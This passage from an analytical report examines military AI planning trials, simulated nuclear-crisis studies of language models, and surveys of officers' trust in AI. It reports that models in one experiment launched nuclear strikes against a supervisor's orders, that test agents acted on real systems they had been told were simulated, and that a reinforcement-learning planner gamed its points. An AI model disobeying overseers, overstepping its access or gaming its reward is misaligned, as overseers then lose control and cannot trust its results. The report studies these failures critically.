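The 48% raises doubts about human review. Claude wanted a person to make sure that machine-made plans are viable, but the reviewers might be the same crews whose own plans failed half the time. Judging a plan is usually easier than making one, and these crews would presumably do better on familiar work. The Air Force could measure how well crews review plans by asking them to sort good machine-made plans from bad ones, but it doesn't appear to have published such a test.

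In May 2026 the Air Force linked three microservices in an experiment called MASH. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the first recommends what the crew could do about a target, the second ranks the means of doing it, and the third adds the support each option needs, such as refuelling. An "orchestrator" from the Air Force Research Laboratory passes data between the different companies' products.

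One captain said a single tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, but with the software they could complete five or six in that time. But the crew had also had a week of practice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that analysts were still working through the data.

Another DASH in July 2026 again focused on recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action, but this time the rules of engagement changed during the scenario, according to *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, U.S. Air Force). The article gives no figures for speed or viability.

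### COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes the US Army's best-documented planning experiment. Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory built a planning assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a commercial language model, without training the model further.

The model works from a standing prompt that defines its role as a commander's assistant and includes short extracts from doctrine on attack and defence. The commander states an objective, such as crossing a river and seizing a position on the far side. The program adds a description of the terrain, including each bridge's coordinates, and lists both sides' units and their positions. The model must then write a named plan, explain why it is feasible and worth the risk, and give every friendly unit one of two commands: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. Ordinary software draws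 the commands as arrows on a map. The commander can ask for changes, such as having both aviation units attack the enemy's aviation, and the model rewrites the plan.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river defended by 17 enemy units. A plan gained ten points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat over a bridge. Across 50 simulated battles, plans from the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than older AI systems that had trained on the same scenario, one of them through 112,000 battles. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% less than an expert human player.

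However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. It gave each unit one command at the start, while the human player kept giving orders throughout. The score understated the difference in losses because one destroyed enemy unit made up for one lost friendly unit, a trade that many commanders would refuse. The enemy was easy to plan against, since nearly all of its units went to fixed positions and stayed there. Some of the improvement after human feedback should be credited to whoever wrote the feedback, because the second of the two standard comments told the model which unit should hold a certain bridge and how to divide most of the others.

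By July 2026 COA-GPT had become a testbed for use with soldiers at Fort Irwin, California, during the army's largest experimental exercise. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes leaders at several levels drawing on a shared map to direct AI agents. The researchers see a major difficulty in conveying an intention clearly to machines when many soldiers and systems have to act on it. The army hasn't published results from the exercise or said how much the agents may do on their own. In a Marine Corps University journal, Gallitelli (2025) uses COA-GPT as a case study and argues that such AI should remain a tool, without "blind dependence on its outputs".

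A project at West Point suggests why an army might prefer a general model for this work. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) trained a narrow planner by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulation and learns from the points it earns. The planner controlled a squad of about ten soldiers attacking a similar squad in a simulated village. It had six hours to find a good plan on a $4,000 to $5,000 computer, roughly the kind a small unit might have with it. Corbett trained five versions, and none found a satisfactory attack.

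Corbett thinks the software settled too early on mediocre routes, but the scoring may also have been at fault. Destroying the enemy squad earned about 9.5 points in all and ended the run. Each decision that took the soldiers closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points, and a run could last 5,000 steps. Three of the five versions averaged around eight points without killing or losing anybody, so they had apparently learned to collect points for moving towards the enemy.

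Software of this kind has to be trained again for every new village and enemy, whereas a language model can start from a written description. Corbett now wants to start the training from the leader's own plan, but this is still untested. The DASH programmers built useful narrow tools in two weeks, so narrow software can evidently do well when the form of the task stays the same.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

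A much larger claim about staff work comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an American headquarters that commands several divisions. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the corps developed the Maven targeting system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. CSET reports that a team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

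In an early exercise, an algorithm found an inflatable tank standing in the open in commercial satellite images. The system passed the target to a Marine missile unit, which hit it. The transfer took 743 minutes, but later improvements cut it to less than a minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The ultimate goal, according to CSET as reported by C4ISRNET, is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, while a commander who looked at every one would have 3.6 seconds.

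It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from AI. The comparison spans roughly two decades in which networks, satellites and digital maps all improved, and it apparently sets peacetime exercises against the staff work for the invasion of Iraq. Much of the 743 minutes was probably spent moving information between unconnected systems, a problem that better data links could fix without AI. A real tank under trees would also be harder to find than an inflatable one in a field.

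*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes Maven as a platform whose tools each handle particular tasks, from tracking objects to drafting courses of action. People still take part in turning raw data into an approved target.

### Ammunition and air tasking

CSET's *Beyond Targeting* looks for similar gains in two other kinds of staff work. Its case studies describe what software could do, so they are weaker evidence than a trial.

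One case is the supply of ammunition to artillery units. A headquarters must know what each unit has left, estimate what it will fire next and get the right shells there in time. The other is the joint air tasking cycle, in which planners turn a commander's aims into each day's flights. Deliberate planning for one day takes 72 hours, so a headquarters that issues a new plan every day has about three in preparation at once, and crews may fly on three-day-old assumptions. CSET thinks software could make both processes faster and more flexible, with fewer people and no loss of quality or human judgment. It suggests the armed forces could then reconsider the decades-old 72-hour timetable.

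CSET concludes that the main obstacle in both cases is access to data. Individual units keep much of the information in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that no other unit uses. A general model could read those slides, but it would need to be given access to them.

CSET also recommends putting such tools into command centres during real operations. US Transportation Command, which moves forces and supplies, did something similar during the war with Iran. In *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, Vincent (2026) reports that technology experts worked alongside the command's operators and prototyped dozens of apps. Dozens of separate apps seem closer to a set of services than to a single agent.

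### Staff colleges, field units and allies

In November 2025, 32 students at the US Army's Command and General Staff College tested their plans in a one-day wargame, using AI to work out the enemy's reactions and the results of each move. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) reports that a small team of students and instructors built the system in little more than a week and loaded it with doctrine and material on the enemy. The students completed nine turns in the day, compared with about two in a normal game with dice.

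The extra turns let the students explore more plans, but the college doesn't seem to have measured whether the AI's predictions were any good. It could have had experienced officers judge the same turns separately, for example. If the AI consistently overrated helicopters, the students would have learned the same wrong lesson nine times instead of twice. The builders knew about the general problem, and one of them, a captain, said AI isn't "a magic box that you turn loose and trust blindly".

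The 4th Infantry Division has used AI in exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, to nominate targets from sensor data, and the commander then decides whether to fire. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) gives no accuracy figures, but it quotes an unusually direct request for general-purpose AI from Joe Welch, who is in charge of acquiring the army's command systems. Welch wants "not just AI target recognition, but generalized AI capabilities", to reduce the mental burden on soldiers.

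As far as is publicly known, allied forces have mostly joined American trials. British and Canadian crews took part in DASH, and four allied countries observed MASH. South Korean researchers have published their own design in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026). One of them worked until 2025 at a government defence agency, planning requirements for ground weapons that use AI, so the interest probably extends beyond academia. But a design is weaker evidence of demand than a trial that an army has paid for.

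### What the trials show about demand

In the trials that reported gains, people ran the process and AI did part of the work.

| Trial | Kind of AI | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| DASH and MASH | Bounded tools, some perhaps built on general models | Chose among the options |
| COA-GPT, 2024 | General model used for a bounded task | Set the objective, corrected the plan and approved it |
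| COA-GPT, 2026 | General models and agents; no results yet | Directed the agents, with an unknown degree of control |
| AGAMOTTO | Bounded tool; no gain in planning | Set the mission |
| XVIII Airborne Corps | Platform of bounded tools | Reviewed targets and decided on strikes |
| Staff college wargame | Probably a general model used for a bounded task | Wrote the plans and questioned the results |

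The entry for DASH is uncertain because the companies are anonymous. *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds* (Osborn, 2026) quotes an organiser who mentions language models and "agentic workflows" when discussing the experiments but does not say which tools used them.

No published trial had an agent run the whole process, so the results can't show whether that would work better. Companies built the microservices that the Air Force asked for. The commander of the DASH laboratory told DefenseScoop that the experiments help the service write exact requirements, so that it can buy what it wants instead of what a vendor thinks it wants. The government owns the orchestrator and can replace any company's product with a better one, which would be harder if a single agent did everything. The Air Force's choice of this design is fairly good evidence that it wants something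 like Drexler's services for battle management, although its reasons have as much to do with procurement as with safety.

The chains of services are getting longer, though. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Breaking Defense points out that software could take on the other 12. On the same assumptions as for the army's seven-step process, software that got each of the 13 steps right 97% of the time would make a mistake in about a third of its unchecked plans. The Air Force also wants to use agents. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Air Force's future plans depend on airmen trusting these agents, which will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

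The sponsors also decide what to publish, and their public affairs offices wrote many of the accounts. The Air Force released the 97% figure within four months of the third sprint. More than six months after MASH, it doesn't appear to have released a comparable figure for that experiment. The analysis may be slow, or the results may be secret or disappointing, and the public can't tell which.

The DASH evaluators judged whether plans were workable, but a workable plan may still lose. COA-GPT's opponent followed a script. Neither trial tested the software against an enemy who had studied it, so Parnas's objection still applies.

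Someone would need to run the same planning task with older and newer models to learn what headquarters would lose if an agreement froze AI capability. The best DASH tool reached 97% on one step with 2025 technology, which suggests that some staff work may not need more capable AI. The July 2026 sprint also covered courses of action and might have allowed a rough comparison, but the Air Force published no scores.

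## Language models in simulated crises and wargames

The planning trials measured whether software could produce a workable plan, not whether a general model would give the same advice twice or what it would recommend once a crisis became dangerous. Researchers, mostly at universities and think tanks, have studied these questions by placing language models in simulated crises and recording their choices. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a "predictability problem", in which a model's behavior in use is hard to anticipate even when the model works as its developers intended. If the problem is serious, armed forces that value predictability have a reason to prefer narrow tools even in a headquarters.

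### The studies of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which language models ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model then described the consequences, which all eight countries read before the next day. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

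The researchers scored every action by its severity. Steps that calmed the situation subtracted 2 points, while posturing added 4, non-violent escalation 12, a violent attack 28 and a nuclear strike 60. In the peaceful scenario, the average daily score for countries run by GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. No model's score fell by a statistically significant amount over the 14 days, though most of the increases between the first day and the last weren't significant either. Sudden jumps were a bigger worry for predictability, because the score in a single run sometimes rose by more than half in one day and the researchers could find no reliable pattern behind the jumps.

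GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear weapon, while GPT-3.5 did so about once per simulation. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI hadn't trained to follow instructions or avoid harm launched them about 20 times per simulation, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." A model's training evidently has a very large effect on how often it uses nuclear weapons.

The same year, *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the results depended on which model the researchers used and how they used it. A model that first wrote out an imaginary discussion among the players showed a different level of aggression from one that only stated the team's actions. Experts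 also disagree with one another about crises, so agreement on half the actions may not be a poor result.

### Measuring inconsistency

A language model produces text by calculating a probability for each possible next word fragment, and the software running it usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At the usual setting, the same request can therefore produce different advice each time.

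In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) measured how much language models' answers differ from one another. They gave five models a version of the same US-China game and let them answer in their own words. For each test, they collected 20 answers and compared all 190 possible pairs. Software rated each pair's similarity in meaning on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. A pair's inconsistency is 1 minus its similarity, and the set's score is the average inconsistency over all pairs.

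Suppose a model gives three answers to a naval crisis. The first is to withdraw the damaged destroyer and open talks, the second is to pull the ship back and start negotiating, and the third is to board the other side's patrol boats. The similarity might be 0.9 between the first and second answers, 0.4 between the first and third, and 0.5 between the second and third. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives inconsistencies of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.4.

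Shrivastava and colleagues altered ordinary texts to learn what these scores mean. Replacing words with synonyms gave a score of 0.08, and rearranging sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as close as possible gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance. All five models' answers varied far more than rewording could explain, and the most varied set scored 0.73.

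One pair of GPT-4 answers, which both recommended going to the United Nations, also scored 0.73. One answer recommended withdrawing the destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops, while the other recommended spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons. A president could defend either, so a high score shows that the advice varies but not that any of it is reckless.

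A low score can also hide a dangerous answer. A commander might ask a model the same question 20 times and get 19 near-copies, with an inconsistency of 0.08 between them, and one answer that recommends something entirely different, with an inconsistency of 0.7 from each of the rest. The average would be only 0.14, which is below the researchers' threshold.

An armed force could set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the most likely next fragment of text. Shrivastava and colleagues tried this with four of the models and 20 rewordings of the same request. The answers varied much less but still differed more than they should have if only the phrasing had changed. Officers rarely phrase a request identically, so a headquarters would see some of this variation at any temperature.

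### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an action and then chose its actual action, which could differ. Both sides moved at once. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

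At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning a large attack on the enemy's homeland. These counts appear to include the accidents, which occurred in most games, so models may have chosen tactical use in somewhat fewer than 95% of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. The menu offered eight concessions, from a very small one to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns.

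GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when games had a deadline. Without a time limit, it lost all four of its games against other models because it held back and its rivals took advantage. With a set final turn, it won six games out of eight and crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in every one. On the final turn of one of these games, Gemini forecast a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats, but GPT-5.2 ordered a broad nuclear campaign. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

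This makes it hard to get to know a model through exercises. A staff could work with a cautious model for a year and learn little about what it would recommend when its side was losing and had an hour left. People also change under pressure, but armies have long experience of how people change and choose commanders partly on that basis.

The models also bluffed. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but 70% of its mid-level moves were more aggressive than its announcements. The game allowed bluffing and the bluffs were aimed at an opponent, so they aren't evidence that a model would mislead its own commander.

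### Hundreds of thousands of answers

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has worked with Scale AI on much larger multiple-choice tests. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, wrote 400 scenarios and swapped countries into them to make 66,473 questions for seven models. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often gave milder advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

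A successor from August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 9,514 questions about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each, and shuffled the order of the options every time. In the questions about escalation, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, and using them. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23%. Nearly all of the nuclear choices were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers.

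Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. Even a fairly consistent model could produce this result, since one that chose the same option 85% of the time would give five matching answers about 44% of the time. A more serious inconsistency is that on 24% of questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42%.

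Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions, giving five matching answers 72% of the time, but it was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use. A military that tested only for predictability might choose it.

The country receiving the advice affected the answers more than the phrasing did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. In the 2025 test, the United States had been among the countries that got the more aggressive advice. The two tests covered different questions, and some differences between countries may be sensible. China, for example, has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a model's advice should reflect that. But a staff that had learned to discount a model's aggressive advice to the United States in 2025 could have made the wrong correction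 a year later.

### One model in different games

The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise the only nuclear-armed country in a two-player game. The model made one decision, on the last turn, when a nuclear launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

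Touchent then added an instruction to do all the analysis in a particular language. With the request in English, the launch rate was 93% when the model was told to reason in English and 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. Telling the model to write its analysis in English, which it was presumably doing anyway, therefore seems to have raised the rate from 40% to 93%, an effect few officers would expect.

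GPT-5.2 appeared in all three of the main 2026 studies, and its behaviour differed enormously between them.

| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leads a nuclear power against another | Tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games |
| Payne, deadline | Same, but the game ends on a set turn | Tactical nuclear use in all of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a real nuclear-armed state, with five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
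| Touchent | Advises the only nuclear power, and launching wins at once | Launch in 93% to 100% of runs |

The games differ so much that no single figure can describe how aggressive GPT-5.2 is. A procurement officer who read only one of these studies could reasonably conclude that the model was very cautious or extremely dangerous, depending on which one it was.

It is also hard to tell whether newer models behave better than older ones. GPT-4 never used a nuclear weapon in the 2024 simulations and its successor often did in Payne's, but Payne's simulations started in a nuclear crisis. A proper comparison would run old and new models through the same game. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models in which stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices and some models launched nuclear strikes against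 a supervisor's orders, which is some evidence that greater intelligence alone doesn't solve the problem.

Such results also go out of date quickly. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release, and a careful study takes longer than that. Jensen and colleagues warn that their findings apply only to the exact versions they tested.

### Why the models escalate

Researchers disagree about the cause. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Panda and Reddie blame the texts that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them.

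League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the design of the games causes the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they put models in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and let them set their own aims and describe their own moves. The countries avoided war, and avoided it again when one side received extra nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't separate the effect of the objective from other differences between their game and Payne's. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that Payne's game tended to reward aggression and forced some of the escalation.

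If League and Dawson are right, the earlier studies exaggerate how aggressive the models are by default. That would reassure commanders only a little, because mission command works by giving subordinates an aim. An agent with a standing order to win a border dispute would be in the same position as the models in the version of the game that went badly. A planning service that compared the likely results of several options might be safer, but nobody has tested that difference directly.

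### How much the simulations prove

Nearly all of these studies test language models without human participants, and critics can fairly object that no military proposes to let a model run a country. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen and colleagues note. The usual reply is that a model can still influence a leader's decision by shaping the assessments and options the leader receives, especially if the leader trusts it too readily. This reply is reasonable, but it supports testing models as advisers to people rather than on their own.

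The multiple-choice format probably distorts the results too, without making them worthless. When the CSIS researchers reran some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and 39% of the others. On arms control, every model that rejected the listed options proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original options didn't allow. But most of the alternatives that models proposed were close to a listed option.

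Few studies compare the models with people. The CSIS nuclear test did not, and *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with business students. It is hard to judge whether 43% is bad without knowing how often five groups of officers would agree on the same 9,514 questions.

Sensitivity to wording weakens any claim that a particular model is a hawk or a dove. It also makes a model's behavior harder to predict, which buyers need to know. A force can reduce this unpredictability by keeping the instructions, language and model version constant and testing that combination. This would be easiest for a bounded tool that gets the same kind of request every day, because users of a general agent would keep using it in conditions where no one had tested it.

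Most of these crises are also far from ordinary staff work. *WARBENCH* (2026) comes closer, with 136 tactical scenarios in which it hid some of the information or added contradictory reports. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for decision quality with full information, and only slightly less when a little was missing. When more was missing, every model's decisions became much worse, and the models relied on whatever simple figures remained. Conflicting intelligence had a similar effect. The Air Force's best planning tool, by contrast, worked from a full briefing that its developers had carefully prepared.

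A model that treats a simulation as a game may behave better when the consequences are real. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling their models that their actions had real consequences. An agent can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. During security tests in 2026, general agents acted on real outside systems that testers had told them were simulated. A commander who lets an agent rehearse an attack in an exercise needs to know that it can't reach the real network, and can't safely rely on the agent to notice the difference. This favours strict limits on an agent's tools and connections, which work even when the agent is wrong about whether a system is real.

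These studies provide evidence about the risks of general-purpose agents, but very little about how much armed forces want them. A defence ministry could accept every finding and still buy the models for supply planning and paperwork, or conclude that a rival's agents were a bigger worry than its own. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil almost two years after Rivera and colleagues published their results.

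## Surveys of officers and soldiers

Surveys provide direct evidence of what military people want, which simulated crises can't. Researchers have surveyed officers and officer cadets in several Western countries since 2019. Respondents generally want a person in control when a machine uses force, and they accept AI more readily for other work. Their answers also depend on whether they are asked about trusting a system, serving beside it or wanting their country to have it.

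### Serving alongside armed robots

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) describes a survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. The trainees said whether they would be willing to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission", with four levels of independence for the robots.

Only 3.3% were at all unwilling when an operator controlled every function, and 6% when the robot could carry out some preprogrammed functions by itself. When it could make preprogrammed decisions about using force within set areas, which is close to bounded autonomy, 51.7% were at least somewhat willing. Galliott and Wyatt say that a majority were unwilling at full autonomy, but their figures for the three services (41.9% in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force) average about 47%. Another 13.2%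 were fully willing, and the rest were somewhat willing or unsure.

The cadets worried most about targeting accuracy, which over 86% rated as an important risk, compared with 75.5% for loss of human control and 59.4% for accountability. More accurate machines could therefore answer some of their objections. Only 26.5% considered lower cost an important benefit, although cost is central to the mission of the Pentagon's new drone command.

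A cadet might refuse to walk beside an armed robot but welcome one flying over enemy positions, so these answers may understate demand. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Galliott and Wyatt cite a 2016 survey of the American public by Michael Horowitz, in which opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons were described as protecting US soldiers and working better than remotely operated ones.

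### What raises or lowers trust

The political scientist Paul Lushenko tried to measure how much each feature of a system affects officers' trust in it, using an experiment in October 2023 (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). The participants were students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are mostly mid-career officers. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, producing over 800 ratings, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*.

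Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war against a peer adversary in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Software randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, accuracy and independence, and how many civilians died. The officers then rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate the average effect of each. The table converts some of the results back to the five-point scale.

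| Change in the scenario | Average change in trust, in points |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy instead of mixed human and machine control | −0.36 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.28 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.36 |
| Highest accuracy instead of the lowest on offer | +0.44 |
| Most civilian casualties instead of the fewest | −1.24 |

Civilian deaths affected the officers' answers over three times as much as full autonomy did, though the size of such effects depends on how extreme the options are. Fully autonomous systems still averaged about 3.4, slightly above the midpoint of the scale. The officers also trusted systems with mixed control more than manually operated ones.

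The officers in Lushenko's experiment rated a new technology used by army forces in a war. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decision-making, but they are weaker evidence about software that advises a commander. The closest the experiment comes to staff work is the officers' preference for using the technology in intelligence work rather than strikes, which suggests that they would accept AI more easily in staff work than in strikes.

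Other groups seem to share this mix of interest and caution. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers weighed largely similar considerations. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow found little support among American cadets for handing decisions entirely to machines.

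### Supporting what they don't trust

In these studies, trust means believing that a system will reliably perform as expected, and support means approving of its adoption. An officer who expects drones to fail fairly often may still support adopting thousands of them.

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports another experiment at the two war colleges, conducted in October 2023. Officers read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A baseline group read a description that specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight. All officers rated their trust in the AI and their support for it from one to five.

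Officers' trust and support were lowest for strategic AI under machine oversight, at 18.8% and 18.3% below the baseline. Human oversight didn't remove their doubts about strategic AI, as trust was still 10.5% below the baseline. But support for battlefield AI under machine oversight was about 6.5% above the baseline, the highest of the four, and significantly higher than trust in the same systems.

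Drexler expected the same division between tactical and strategic decisions. The result also shows why a survey that measures only trust may underestimate demand. One officer in the other experiment wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that AI was a big part of the future.

AI may end up making strategic decisions, the work for which these officers trusted it least. In the Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss the argument that machines are more likely to take over such decisions than individual decisions to kill.

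Rivalry's effect on officers' views is less clear. Officers who thought other countries' adoption of AI compelled the United States to follow tended to trust it more. But when Lushenko randomly varied which other country had the technology, trust did not change significantly, even when the country was China or Russia. The randomised result is better evidence about cause, but it doesn't show whether rivalry increases support, since an officer can want a weapon because the enemy has it without believing that it works well.

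### AI that gives orders

A Finnish survey is more relevant to headquarters work. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turunen and Keinonen, surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025. Most had served for 10 to 15 years. The officers rated their agreement with six statements, assuming that each practice was legal and that other NATO members had approved something similar.

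One statement was that advanced AI could independently manage "precisely defined and limited military operations, including giving orders to soldiers". In their comments, many officers insisted that a person must make decisions that affect lives. Some thought AI could issue an order when there was practically no alternative, and others suggested it could command machines but not people.

Turunen and Keinonen conclude that the officers strongly support AI for demanding tasks if a human stays "on the loop". That phrase usually means that a person supervises and can step in, but in many of their comments the officers asked for a person to have the last word. An AI agent that sent out orders while an officer watched would meet the first condition but not the second.

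Another statement proposed limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Several officers called this a deliberate weakening of their own forces. By autumn 2025 most responses favoured using AI as widely as possible, on the grounds that such limits would only give an adversary the advantage. Different students took the course each year, which may partly explain the change.

The officers were more cautious about relying directly on an AI-generated picture of where forces are and what they are doing. Many would do so only after thorough testing. Some expected the AI-generated picture to be better than one made by people, but still wanted a person to interpret it.

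This is fairly good evidence that future staff officers want AI with broad competence and limited authority. Their resistance to limits on its use also matters for an international agreement, though the statement didn't specify whether Russia would accept the same limits. The American officers' greater trust in internationally regulated systems suggests that they might be more willing to accept rules that bind both sides.

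### Whether people exercise the control they want

An officer who insists on making the final decision may still approve whatever the machine suggests because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defences contributed to three deaths. The causes included the system's errors in telling friend from enemy and an established practice of leaving it on automatic settings.

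The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's good advice. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian but the crew overrode it.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 members of the public use such advice. The sample included 1,000 people from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they faced ten harder rounds, with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they received a second opinion from either a human analyst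 or an AI and could change their answer. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in training.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that, when the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. They attribute this to beginners distrusting AI, people who know a little overestimating it, and people who know more recognising its limits.

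That pattern comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't prove that an officer's reliance would rise and fall in the same way with training. Few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly. Changing an answer also isn't always a mistake, since the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants had got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had some reason to doubt their own judgment and listen to somebody else.

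Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, though these percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

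Military training may explain some of the difference, but the experiment can't isolate its effect. The cadets did much better in practice, with 77% correct compared with 52% for the civilian students, and took the survey three years later. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores but not for every other way the two groups might differ.

They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about as often as the public. The figure probably exaggerates algorithm aversion, because the number of trials suggests that it includes trials in which cadets kept an answer that already matched the advice.

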